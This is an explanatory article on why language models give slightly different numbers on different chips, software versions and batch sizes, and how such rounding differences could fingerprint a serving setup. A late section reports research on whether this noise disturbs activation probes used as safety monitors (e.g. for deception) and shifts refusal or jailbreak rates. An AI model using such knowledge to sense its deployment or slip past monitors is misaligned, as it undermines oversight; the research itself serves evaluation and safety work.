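# Numerical nondeterminism and what it can reveal about the hardware and software a language model runs on

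## Why does the same model give different numbers on different machines?

A large language model given the same prompt usually produces slightly different numbers when it runs on a different type of chip, under a different version of the same software, or together with a larger or smaller group of other users' prompts. The results differ in their last few digits, even though the model is mathematically a fixed function that should return the same numbers every time. Engineers call this numerical nondeterminism. At first it was mainly a nuisance for people who wanted reproducible results. It now also interests people who want to know what hardware and software a model is running on, because the differences depend on both in a mostly repeatable way.

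A model's serving setup consists of the chip, the software, the number format (how the machine stores and computes numbers), the batch size (how many requests it processes together) and the way the work is divided across chips. Users rarely know these details, which can vary even within one service. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a company statement that Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Two people who send the same question to the same model may therefore get answers computed with different arithmetic.

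### From prompt to tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for how well each token in its vocabulary would come next. The software turns the logits into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random according to them, which is why a chatbot words its answer differently each time. A user can switch off this deliberate randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero. The software then always takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

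The same model can give different text for the same prompt because its logits vary from run to run. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, opens by noting that answers still vary at temperature zero, both from commercial services and when people run an open inference engine on their own hardware. (An inference engine, such as the widely used vLLM or SGLang, is the software that runs a trained model and groups users' requests.) When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a change in the last digits of the logits can swap their order. The model reads its own output back in, so everything after the swap may differ too.

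*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases in how an engine handles a request. In the first, prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each of them in a memory called the KV cache. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. Each step takes in the latest token, adds an entry to the cache and yields the next token.

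A single decode step for one user is far too little work to keep a modern GPU busy, so the engine processes many users' requests in a batch. Hugging Face's *Continuous batching architecture* describes the usual arrangement, in which a scheduler removes finished requests and admits waiting ones at every generation step. The scheduler may also split a long prompt into pieces and process them between other users' decode steps. The batch size for any one request can therefore change from one token to the next, depending on traffic that its sender cannot see.

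### Rounding, and why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of a neural network's numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a mantissa that holds the significant digits. The mantissa has a fixed length, so any digits that don't fit are lost. Thinking Machines illustrates this with a decimal format that keeps three digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but the format can only hold 1250.

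Real formats use binary digits. The table lists the three that matter most here. It gives the bit counts for each, from *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), and the result of storing 1.00012 in each, an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025).

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Next number above 1 | 1.00012 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 1.0000001 | 1.00012004 |
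| fp16 | 5 | 10 | about 1.00098 | 1 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 1.0078 | 1 |

The two 16-bit formats divide their bits differently between range and precision. Bf16 covers the same range as fp32 but in much coarser steps, while fp16 has finer steps than bf16 but cannot represent anything above 65,504.

In exact arithmetic, (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c), so the grouping of a long sum doesn't matter. In floating-point arithmetic, the machine rounds after each addition, so the grouping can change the result. Yuan and colleagues use the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16. The next bf16 value above 1 is about 1.0078, so sums below the halfway point of about 1.0039 round down to 1 and sums above it round up. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding the small numbers to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each addition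 rounds back down.

- Small numbers first: 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043, and 1 + 0.0043 = 1.0043, which lies above the halfway point and rounds up to 1.0078.
- Large number early: 1 + 0.0016 = 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Then 1 + 0.0027 = 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

The same three numbers give the same answer in either order in fp32, but Yuan and colleagues show that for 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the order changes the last bit in both formats. More mantissa bits make the discrepancy smaller but don't remove it. When large terms cancel, the discrepancy can be as large as the answer. Badash and colleagues add 65504, −65504 and 1 in fp16 and get 1 with one grouping and 0 with the other.

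A language model mostly computes sums like these, because its main operation is matrix multiplication, in which each output number is typically the sum of thousands of products. Hardware reduces the problem somewhat. *Numerical accuracy* (2021), from the standard neural-network library PyTorch, notes that GPUs usually keep the running total of a 16-bit multiplication in fp32, although some newer chips may keep intermediate totals at lower precision for speed. Rounding the final total back to 16 bits removes many of the differences caused by a change in order. But when a total lies close to the halfway point between two bf16 values, a small difference can change the rounded result by a full bf16 step.

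### From batch size to a different number

If a machine always added the same numbers in the same order, it would make the same rounding errors each time. The order changes because of how programmers make code run fast on a GPU.

A GPU carries out each operation by running a small program called a kernel on many cores at once. For a matrix multiplication, the natural approach is to cut the output into rectangular tiles and give each core a tile, so that each sum stays within one core. This works well when there are plenty of tiles. In an example from Thinking Machines, a 1024 by 1024 output is cut into 128 by 128 tiles. That makes only 64 tiles for the 132 cores of an NVIDIA H100, so more than half the cores would be idle.

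The usual remedy, called split-K, is to divide each long sum among several cores and then combine their partial totals in a further step. For four products, the machine computes ((p₁ + p₂) + p₃) + p₄ without a split and (p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄) with a split in two. The two results are equal in exact arithmetic but sometimes differ on a chip, as the bf16 example showed.

Whether a kernel splits its work, and into how many parts, depends on the shape of the input, which includes the batch size. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) shows this dependence in a piece of attention code. Attention is the operation by which a model uses information from earlier tokens, stored in the cache. To keep the amount of parallel work roughly constant, the code divides a target number by a multiple of the batch size to get the number of splits. For requests with long contexts, this works out to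 summing the cache in 64 parts for a request alone on the chip, 9 in a batch of 8, and 2 in a batch of 64. Traffic therefore affects the rounding, because it sets the batch size, which determines the number of splits and so the order of addition.

The missing property is batch invariance. Bao and colleagues define it as follows. Let K be a kernel, x one request's input, and c and c′ any two batches in which x appears, at positions i and i′. The kernel is batch invariant if, for every such x, c and c′,

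K(c)ᵢ = K(c′)ᵢ′, bit for bit,

with hardware and software held fixed. Mathematically the equation ought to hold trivially, since matrix multiplication treats each row of a batch separately. PyTorch's documentation nonetheless warns that the first element of a batched product need not match the same product computed alone. Thinking Machines demonstrates it with a few lines of code: multiply one row by a matrix, then multiply the same row as part of a batch of 2,048, and compare. The largest difference was about 1,669. (The inputs are extreme, with terms of up to a million that largely cancel, so this is a demonstration that the effect exists and no guide to its usual size.)

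Not every operation behaves this way. Gond and colleagues examined the common ones and found that matrix multiplication from cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library, lacks batch invariance, as do the default normalization kernels in vLLM and SGLang, while a popular attention kernel has it if the operator disables splitting. Most of the kernels they list give a request the same result at any position in the batch, as long as the total size stays the same. Changing the batch size doesn't always change the numbers either. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran unmodified engines at many batch sizes and found that neighbouring sizes, such as 4 and 5, sometimes gave identical numbers, and that during prefill batch size had no effect for prompts above roughly 4,000 tokens. Prompts that long fill the chip at any batch size, and the library seems to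 use the same kernel for all of them.

### What the chip fixes and what the software decides

Batch size is one of several things that change the order of addition, and findings about it don't necessarily apply to a change of chip or number format. The chip has its own effect, which is narrower and more permanent than one might expect.

Most of a model's arithmetic takes place in tensor cores, hardware units that multiply and add whole blocks of numbers in a single instruction. The circuit fixes the order of addition within that instruction, and software cannot change it. On NVIDIA's A100, Cankaya explains, a unit adds eight products to the running total at once, and an instruction chains two such steps. The precision inside the unit also varies between generations. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) reports accumulation with 24 bits on the V100, 25 on the A100 and 26 on the H100.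 NVIDIA does not document these details, so researchers inferred them by feeding the chips inputs whose results would expose a single bit. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) points out that matrix units do not comply with IEEE 754, the standard that prescribes how floating-point operations round, so two generations can give different results for the same instruction. Separate circuits for exponentials and square roots use approximations that also differ by chip.

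The ordinary scalar units on the same GPUs do follow the standard. For the operation they use most, a multiplication and addition in one step, they return the same bits on every NVIDIA generation. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used this fact in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* to separate the chip's effect from the software's. They ran the same seven matrix multiplications on three chips (A100, L40S and H100). With kernels that used only scalar arithmetic in a fixed order, all three chips agreed on every bit. When cuBLAS did the same multiplications in fp32, none of the seven results matched on all three chips. They attribute the mismatches to cuBLAS selecting different kernels for different chips, and the cases where two chips agreed to cuBLAS selecting the same kernel for both.

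Much of what looks like a hardware difference arises because software libraries check which chip they are running on and pick the code that runs fastest there. Some systems time several candidates on the machine itself and pick the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same search of this kind on three chips, it chose the same configuration on all three for only three of nine shapes. Repeating the search on one chip changed the choice for one of the nine.

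Software versions matter for the same reason. A developer in the NVIDIA forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0* quotes the cuBLAS documentation as guaranteeing the same bits at every run on GPUs with the same architecture and number of cores, but not across versions. On the A100, Cankaya found that updating CUDA, NVIDIA's programming toolkit, from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing, while moving from version 11.8 to an early version 12 shifted a model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent.

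Splitting a model across GPUs changes its outputs only when the split divides a sum between them. If each GPU holds a slice of every layer (tensor parallelism), the GPUs must add their partial totals, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) cites earlier findings that outputs diverge when the number of slices changes. If each GPU instead holds consecutive complete layers, it only passes data to the next GPU. Cankaya ran a model this way on one, two and four A100s and got identical results.

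Cankaya also found that two A100s of different builds, at two different cloud companies, gave exactly the same output. The variation therefore doesn't come from flaws in individual chips. Someone could use it to infer the type of chip, but not the particular card or the building it is in.

### Dice, or arithmetic with hidden inputs?

Until recently, people often explained varying answers at temperature zero by saying that GPUs are inherently a little random. On this account, thousands of threads work at once, and the order in which they finish decides the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues describe the sum this way, with an order "determined by thread scheduling". If this were the main cause, the variation would be nearly random and would reveal little about the hardware or software.

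Thinking Machines quotes that passage and disputes it. It first points out that multiplying the same two bf16 matrices a thousand times on a GPU gives bitwise identical results, even though the GPU does the work in parallel. Thread timing can affect the result only if a kernel uses atomic adds, in which many cores add to one shared total and the hardware guarantees that every contribution is included, but not the order in which they are added. Programmers can avoid atomic adds with little loss of speed, for example by having each core store its partial total and then combining the totals in a fixed order. According to Thinking Machines, a typical forward pass (one run of the model from input to logits) contains no atomic adds.

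The server as a whole is therefore deterministic, since the same requests in the same batches always produce the same answers. But a user controls only one of those requests. The others determine the server's load, which determines the batch size, and because the kernels are not batch invariant, the user's answers vary for no apparent reason. Thinking Machines tested this by switching to batch-invariant kernels on a server running a large Qwen model. A thousand completions of one prompt at temperature zero, which had varied with the original kernels, were then identical.

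That is a very direct test, and later work by others mostly agrees with it. Gond and colleagues give the same account of the cause. Cankaya repeated runs of Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models with the serving setup held fixed, and found bit-identical results except in some models with integer quantization (a way of storing the weights in fewer bits). Those exceptions came from one kernel containing atomic adds. A Qwen model that varied with this kernel gave bit-identical results with a different kernel and the same type of quantization.

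Some authors, including Cooper and colleagues, describe split-K as a race between threads. That is correct for versions of split-K that use atomic adds. Researchers disagree about how often inference engines call such kernels, but Cankaya's evidence suggests they seldom do. Some training kernels, however, do use atomic adds.

The Thinking Machines argument explains the variation only on a server with one type of chip and one software version. *DiFR* (2025), a study of how to check a provider's outputs, notes that real deployments often mix GPU types, software stacks and custom kernels. In such a service, batch size is one of several hidden inputs, so batch-invariant kernels alone would not make its answers agree.

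Some GPU computations do vary randomly from run to run, and programmers can choose to allow this. One NVIDIA library offers three settings for sums: no guarantee of reproducibility, which permits atomic adds; the same result at every run on one GPU, which is the default and uses a fixed tree of additions; and the same result on different GPUs. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues measured what happens without the guarantee. They took arrays of a million numbers, summed each array 10,000 times with a kernel that combined its partial totals by atomic adds, and compared the totals with a fixed-order sum. The totals varied from run to run, and the average and width of the scatter differed between types of GPU. An observer could therefore learn something about the chip from many repetitions,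 but almost nothing from a single run.

### What a repeatable error can carry

Most of the variation, then, is repeatable, and the whole subject turns on this. One can write a model's logits as

logits = f(weights, prompt; chip, software, number format, division across chips, batch size).

The user supplies the prompt and knows nothing for certain about the terms after the semicolon. Since f gives the same result whenever all its inputs are the same, an unexpected last digit must come from those hidden terms, and someone who knows f well enough can try to infer them from it.

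Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates each rounding step of several NVIDIA GPUs. For one attention block of a small Qwen model processing a 4,000-token text, all 71 million intermediate values matched those from the real chips. He argues that rounding errors can therefore serve as a signature of the hardware and software in use. A numerical fingerprint is a pattern of rounding differences characteristic of one serving setup.

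Different setups can produce the same bits, so even exact outputs can't always identify the setup that produced them. Batches of 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical results, and so did the two neighbouring CUDA versions. A fingerprint can at best narrow the setup down to a group of candidates that produce the same bits, and the size of that group depends on which unknown part of the setup one is trying to infer.

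Security researchers call this kind of leak a side channel, meaning information that escapes through how a machine carries out a computation rather than through its intended result. The standard examples are physical, such as a chip's power consumption revealing a secret key. Here the channel is the rounding, and three parties might be able to read it. An outsider sees the model's text and, with some services, the probabilities behind it. A researcher with access to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers inside it, sees far more of the rounding before the choice of a token discards it. The third party is the model itself, since each layer computes with the rounded numbers from the layer before.

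An outsider or a researcher can run the same prompt on a known machine and compare the numbers, but a model in the middle of a computation has only one set. Its input does not include the numbers a different chip would have produced.

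## How often do rounding differences change what a model writes?

Most rounding differences don't change the text, because they affect greedy decoding only when the top two candidate tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two bf16 runs of one model on the same question. In the first run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the second, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent, and the two answers differed from that word on.

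A change in serving setup makes a model's two highest-ranked tokens swap places when it lowers the first token's logit, relative to the second's, by more than the gap between them. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured this gap and its change for a small Qwen model in fp16, running each text first alone and then in a batch of 32. Of 32,640 next-token choices, 62 changed. All 62 had a gap below 0.05, although only 4.3 percent of choices had a gap that small. When they ran the texts alone a second time as a control, no choices changed.

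Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, found no sign that small errors build up in the KV cache before the first differing token in the five open models they tested. The cache of a batched run stayed at a small, constant distance from that of a reference run until that token. The distance then jumped, by a factor of 41 for one set of entries in the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Long answers still diverge more often, because they contain more near-ties.

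### From one token to a whole answer

Chu and colleagues found that changing the batch size altered 0.3 to 1.3 percent of tokens, counting only up to the first difference in each answer. If each token has an independent 0.5 percent chance of changing, the probability that two runs still agree after n tokens is 0.995ⁿ, which is 53 percent for 128 tokens and less than 1 percent for 1,000.

Measurements on whole answers roughly fit this arithmetic. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) reports on a bf16 model that normally processed one new token at a time. Making it check four tokens at once, as some speed-up methods do, changed 32 percent of greedy answers by token 64 and 60 percent by token 128, or about 0.6 to 0.7 percent per token. Running the prompts in padded batches of four changed 69 percent of answers within 128 tokens.

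Thinking Machines ran the best-known test of this kind, which its batch-invariant kernels later passed. The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a server running a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. The server returned 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended partway through a sentence about Feynman's birth. At the next token, 992 answers went on to "Queens, New York" and 8 to "New York City", so nearly all the variety came from later near-ties.

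If rounding varied randomly and independently at every step, 1,000 answers of this length would hardly ever coincide, and there would be far more than 80 distinct ones. The repeats are consistent with the server's load determining the rounding, since many requests would have passed through the same series of batch sizes.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) reports the most systematic measurements. Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in fp32, fp16 and bf16. Each model generated 20 tokens greedily from short texts such as film reviews and text messages. Khatri then compared runs of the same model on the same inputs.

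| Difference between the two runs | First token differs | Token 20 differs |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, both runs in fp32 | 0% | 0% |
| Batch size, both runs in fp16 | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Batch size, both runs in bf16 | 2.1% | 25.1% |
| Number format, fp32 and fp16 | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| Number format, fp32 and bf16 | 2.6% | 31.7% |
| Number format, fp16 and bf16 | 2.9% | 29.7% |

In fp32, none of the 5,610 comparisons per model showed a different token at any position Khatri recorded. The first three rows isolate batch size, because each comparison used a single type of GPU. The last three rows include pairs that also differ in batch size, and two of those rows partly reflect a change of GPU, because the two larger models needed a different one for fp32. Gemma has no fp16 results because its internal values exceeded the largest number fp16 can hold and the computation failed.

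The difference between bf16 and fp16 follows from their step sizes, which are eight times as large in bf16. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found the same ratio when they changed the batch size: the smallest change in the logit gap was 0.0625 in bf16 and 0.0078 in fp16. On the same GPU and the same texts, changing the batch size altered 320 choices in bf16, 45 in fp16 and none in fp32.

Changing a model's number format is a separate experiment, since it changes the rounding of every operation even when the order of addition stays the same. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared bf16 with fp16 on identical hardware and found that between 49 and 100 percent of greedy answers differed, depending on the model and the task. For a small Llama-type model on 100 school mathematics problems, 59 answers differed. In 30 of those, the two leading tokens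 had exactly the same logit in bf16 because the format was too coarse to separate them, so an arbitrary rule chose between them.

These rates depend on input length and batch size. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested inputs of several lengths in bf16 and found that batch size had no effect at 512 tokens. At 384 tokens, a batch of 32 had no effect, but batches of 8 and 16 changed the logit gap at more than half of the positions. Someone who tested only 512-token inputs would conclude that the system was perfectly reproducible. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar case. One prompt gave the same answer alone, in batches of 32 and 128, and among 128 mixed requests, but in a batch of 8 the answer differed from token 58 onwards.

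### How far do benchmark scores move?

A different answer is often equally good. Two runs may word a solution differently but reach the same result, so scores vary much less than the text does.

Yuan and colleagues measured this for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each model with greedy decoding in twelve configurations, combining two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). Their headline result is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. In bf16, they report that its accuracy varied by up to 9 percent and the length of its responses differed by 9,000 tokens.

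Both figures are standard deviations across the twelve configurations on AIME'24, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.0 point, even though the twelve answers diverged on 99.6 percent of the problems. In fp32, its AIME'24 score was the same in all twelve configurations.

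The 9,000-token difference in answer length is harder to dismiss, because on all five benchmarks the two reasoning models' answers to a given problem varied by thousands of tokens in bf16. The two ordinary models' answers varied by about 210 tokens at most. Reasoning models write far more, and Yuan and colleagues found that the two most likely next tokens in these models are often very close in probability. The serving setup is therefore a large source of error when measuring how concisely a model reasons. These figures combine the effects of chip, GPU count and batch size. When Yuan and colleagues varied the three separately, they found no clear pattern in the accuracy scores.

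Du and colleagues compared a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers in bf16 and fp16, problem by problem. On a mathematics benchmark, 19 percent of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse when the format was switched, though many of these changes cancel out in the average score. The outcomes of the model's code were much more stable. Only 26 percent of its programs matched token for token, but 98 percent had the same outcome when run.

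Larger differences between two published scores usually have another cause. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models on five inference engines and a reference implementation, with the GPU, the 16-bit format and a batch size of one held fixed. On one benchmark, the DeepSeek model's score ranged from 61.9 to 78.5 percent, a spread of 16.6 points. Most of that came from hidden defaults. The engine with the lowest score, Ollama, added an extra token at the start of the prompt and penalised the model for repeating words. Removing the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points, and removing the extra token raised it by 7.4. (They tested each correction separately, so the two gains don't simply add up.)

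Once they had aligned such settings, the remaining differences, due to rounding, were smaller and had no consistent direction. Turning off one engine's reuse of stored prompt computations, for example, raised the same model's accuracy on a set of 198 science questions by 3.5 points, or seven questions. Inference engines may therefore be easier to identify from their output than the size of their rounding differences would suggest, but a successful identification may not depend on rounding at all.

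Evaluators often avoid greedy decoding and instead average over several random samples, which reduces the effect of rounding differences but doesn't eliminate it. On AIME'24, Yuan and colleagues found that the DeepSeek model's average score in bf16 had a standard deviation across six configurations of 1.7 points with 16 samples per problem and 0.4 with 64. In fp32 the standard deviations were 1.2 and 0.7, so ordinary sampling noise probably accounts for most of the spread here. On the larger MATH500 set, scores varied less in fp32 than in bf16 for all four models.

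### The probabilities behind the text

Most numerical variation doesn't change any tokens, so it isn't visible in the text, but someone who can see the model's probabilities can observe it directly. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) recorded the ten most likely tokens at each step for four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, all in bf16, on three NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910. They ran each test prompt 50 times at a fixed batch size, alongside different companion prompts, and stopped comparing at the first differing token so that the preceding text was the same in every run.

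About 90 percent of the probabilities hardly moved, while roughly 1 percent varied by as much as 5 percentage points. The variation was large only for tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. Fu and colleagues trace this to the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities. With just two candidate tokens and a logit difference d, the first has probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

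and a small change δ in d changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, a token at 50 percent moves by 2.5 points and a token at 99 percent by only 0.1. The logits themselves varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the model's uncertainty at a given word determines how much of the rounding comes through.

The amount of variation was nearly the same on all four chips and for all four models, and it didn't depend on model size in a further test of models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. An observer therefore can't identify a chip by measuring how noisy its probabilities are. Any numerical fingerprint would have to come from the particular pattern of differences, which Fu and colleagues did not examine. Their result also suggests that evaluators can use a single run to see how many of a model's choices were close, and therefore how sensitive its answers are to the serving setup.

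Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches and Yuan and colleagues found less, but they measured different kinds of variation. Fu and colleagues kept the chip fixed and varied the other prompts in the batch, whereas Yuan and colleagues kept the batch size fixed and varied the type and number of GPUs. Fu and colleagues may have found more variation because the lengths of the other prompts can differ more in a larger batch, though neither group tested this.

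### Does the noise point anywhere, and does it mislead monitors?

Khatri also recorded activations at four depths in each model and four positions in the text. In bf16, changing the batch size moved the activation vectors at the end of the prompt by about 1 percent of their length for the two larger models and 0.5 percent for Gemma. In fp16, the shift was about one-eighth as large. In fp32, the two larger models ran on an A100 and produced almost exactly the same bits at every batch size. Gemma ran on the same chip throughout, and changing its batch size in bf16 moved the activations slightly more than converting the model from fp32 to bf16 did.

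Khatri tested whether larger batches push the activations in a consistent direction by comparing the results for batches of 4, 8 and 16. In all 224 cases outside fp32, the three results were about equally far apart. A consistent push would have made the distance from 4 to 16 roughly the sum of the distances from 4 to 8 and from 8 to 16. Each batch size instead behaves like a separate draw of rounding noise.

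This rules out a simple signal inside the model that rises with the number of requests, but each of the three batch sizes could still produce its own fixed pattern. Such patterns would also lie at equal distances from one another, and the rounding for a given input and setup repeats exactly. Khatri did not train a classifier to recognise the batch size, so the experiment does not show whether one could.

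Khatri mainly asked whether the noise disturbs probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, for instance to detect deception or a harmful request. Some AI companies use probes as safety monitors because they reuse activations the model already computes and so need little extra computation. A company may train a probe with one batch size and number format, then use it with others. Khatri trained 768 probes, some linear and some small neural networks, and tested each in every other available combination of batch size and number format.

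At the end of the prompt, where both runs had read the same text, changing the setup altered 0.076 percent of the probes' verdicts and moved no probe's accuracy by more than 0.47 points. At the twentieth generated token, 2.8 percent of verdicts changed, almost all of them because the text had changed. Verdicts differed in 0.15 percent of cases where the two runs had produced the same tokens and in 12.9 percent where the tokens had diverged. When both runs used fp32 and only the batch size changed, none of the 201,960 verdicts differed.

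Changing the batch size in bf16 altered 0.14 percent of the probes' verdicts at the prompt but 2.1 percent of the model's first tokens. A probe decides between two well-separated classes, while the model chooses among 100,000 or more tokens, and its top candidates are often nearly tied. The probes' verdicts changed in each direction about equally often, with 6,671 changing one way and 6,813 the other at token 20. Average accuracy therefore moved by only 0.31 points and did not reflect nine-tenths of the changes.

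These results are reassuring, but the tasks were easy. The probes classified the sentiment of film reviews and detected spam, with batches of at most 16. A real safety monitor has to catch rare events with very few false alarms, so more of its cases would lie near the decision boundary. Khatri therefore expects it to be more sensitive to rounding differences.

Refusals are a more direct test of safety behaviour. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, compared models' answers to harmful and ordinary prompts under different batch conditions. An automated scorer initially flagged changes in 0.51 percent of safety answers and 0.14 percent of ordinary ones. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and judged 17 to be real. The rest were mostly scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected rate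 was about 0.16 percent. Across 15 models, the rate of changes ranged from zero to 2.39 percent, and safety answers were no more likely to change than ordinary ones. More answers moved towards refusal (159) than towards compliance (81).

Pape and colleagues report a much larger effect from switching engines, which shifted the DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) by 8.9 points. Rounding may have had little to do with this, because that model's scores depended heavily on hidden defaults.

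### What evaluators should report

Rounding differences typically move a score by a point or two on a benchmark of several hundred questions, and by several points on a very small one. They could therefore explain a one-point gap between two models, but a ten-point gap is more likely to come from a difference in prompts or settings. Most of these measurements come from open models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, so the size of the effect in the largest commercial models is uncertain.

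Readers of a published score often can't check any of this. Pape and colleagues examined 9,018 papers whose authors ran open models themselves. Of the 2,257 that came without code, only 36 percent named the inference engine. Pape and colleagues ask evaluators to report the engine and its version, the exact model file, the number format, the hardware, the decoding settings and the prompt handling. For commercial services, where much of this is hidden, they recommend giving the date and any identifier the provider supplies for its current system, and repeating important tests. The results on batching are a reason to report batch size and input length too.

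Yuan and colleagues recommend taking several random samples per question and reporting error bars, or using fp32 when relying on a single greedy run. Results for individual questions are also worth publishing, because changes that cancel out don't show up in averages. For monitors, Khatri recommends reporting how often individual verdicts change, and separating cases where the text stayed the same from cases where it diverged. Kadadekar advises running refusal tests at the batch setting users will get, since a model may refuse a prompt near the boundary between refusing and answering during testing but answer it in deployment.

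## Can an outside observer tell what a model runs on from its answers?

Under controlled conditions, an outsider can often identify a model's serving setup from its output probabilities, and sometimes from its text alone. But in the experiments that worked well, the observer knew the model and had a working copy of each setup that might be in use. An outsider can meet those requirements for many services built on open models, but not for the private systems of the largest AI companies.

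### Machines that compute identically

Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, started this line of work with image classifiers. They ran three networks on nine computers, three of their own and six rented from Google and Amazon. All nine used ordinary processors (CPUs) and the same version of the TensorFlow library. The researchers had each network's weights and could see its confidence scores, the probabilities it gives to the possible labels. They grouped the machines whose scores matched bit for bit. The nine machines fell into four groups with the smallest network and six with each of the two larger ones.

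The groups mostly followed processor generation. Two Skylake chips, one at each cloud company, gave identical results. Another Amazon machine, whose processor generation the company had not disclosed, produced the same scores as a Broadwell chip at Google on all three networks. An Amazon machine that was supposed to have a Broadwell chip did not match it on the larger networks. Schlögl and colleagues could not rule out that Amazon had supplied a newer chip, because the cloud companies promise only a minimum generation.

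They also separated the chip's effect from the software's. A mobile version of TensorFlow can plan a computation on one machine and carry it out on another. When three machines carried out the same plan, their results were identical. Plans prepared on different machines usually gave different results, even when run on the same machine. The differences therefore came from choices the software made after checking which chip it was on, as Cooper and colleagues later found for GPUs.

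Schlögl and colleagues call a group of matching machines an equivalence class. For a model f and a set of inputs X, two setups a and b are in the same class if

f_a(x) = f_b(x), bit for bit, for every x in X.

An observer cannot use the outputs to tell apart two setups in the same class, which limits accuracy. Suppose N setups are equally likely and fall into K classes. An observer who always finds the right class must still guess among its n setups, with a 1/n chance of being right. Averaged over all the setups, the best possible accuracy is K/N. For the nine machines, that is 44 percent with the smallest network and 67 percent with the larger ones, compared with 11 percent for a blind guess.

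The best possible accuracy can be much lower when many candidates are similar. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) extended the work to 75 platforms. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), which builds on that study, reports that one image classifier split those 75 into at most 26 classes. A perfect observer could name the exact platform only 35 percent of the time. The observer would still learn something useful, because the boundaries between classes followed the special instructions each processor supports.

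Whether two setups can be told apart depends on the model and the inputs as well as the machines, and a larger computation gives them more chances to differ. *FloatDoor* (2026) compared 23 platforms running a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in bf16, including NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs, Apple chips and several makes of server processor. Only two pairs were indistinguishable, one of Intel chips and one of AMD chips. The comparison used the model's internal activations, which customers never see. Each later step discards information, so setups with different activations may produce the same probabilities, and more of them will produce the same text.

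Two GPUs of the same type normally fall into one class. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) treats rounding as a way to identify the GPU model but not the individual GPU, which fits Cankaya's result for two A100s. Individual GPUs do differ in other ways. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) ran a purpose-built test function on 24 NVIDIA H200s and found that results from one GPU were generally closer to each other than to results from other GPUs, with occasional outliers. But this test requires running one's own code on the GPU, which a customer who can only send prompts cannot do.

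### When the last digit changes the label

Many classifiers return only a label, which hides small differences in confidence. In an example from Schlögl and colleagues, two Intel processors labeled an image of a shirt "shirt" with a confidence of 0.98742348, and an AMD processor returned the same label with 0.98742346. For an image on the boundary between two labels, the Intel processors returned "shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011, while the AMD processor returned "coat" with 0.49999996.

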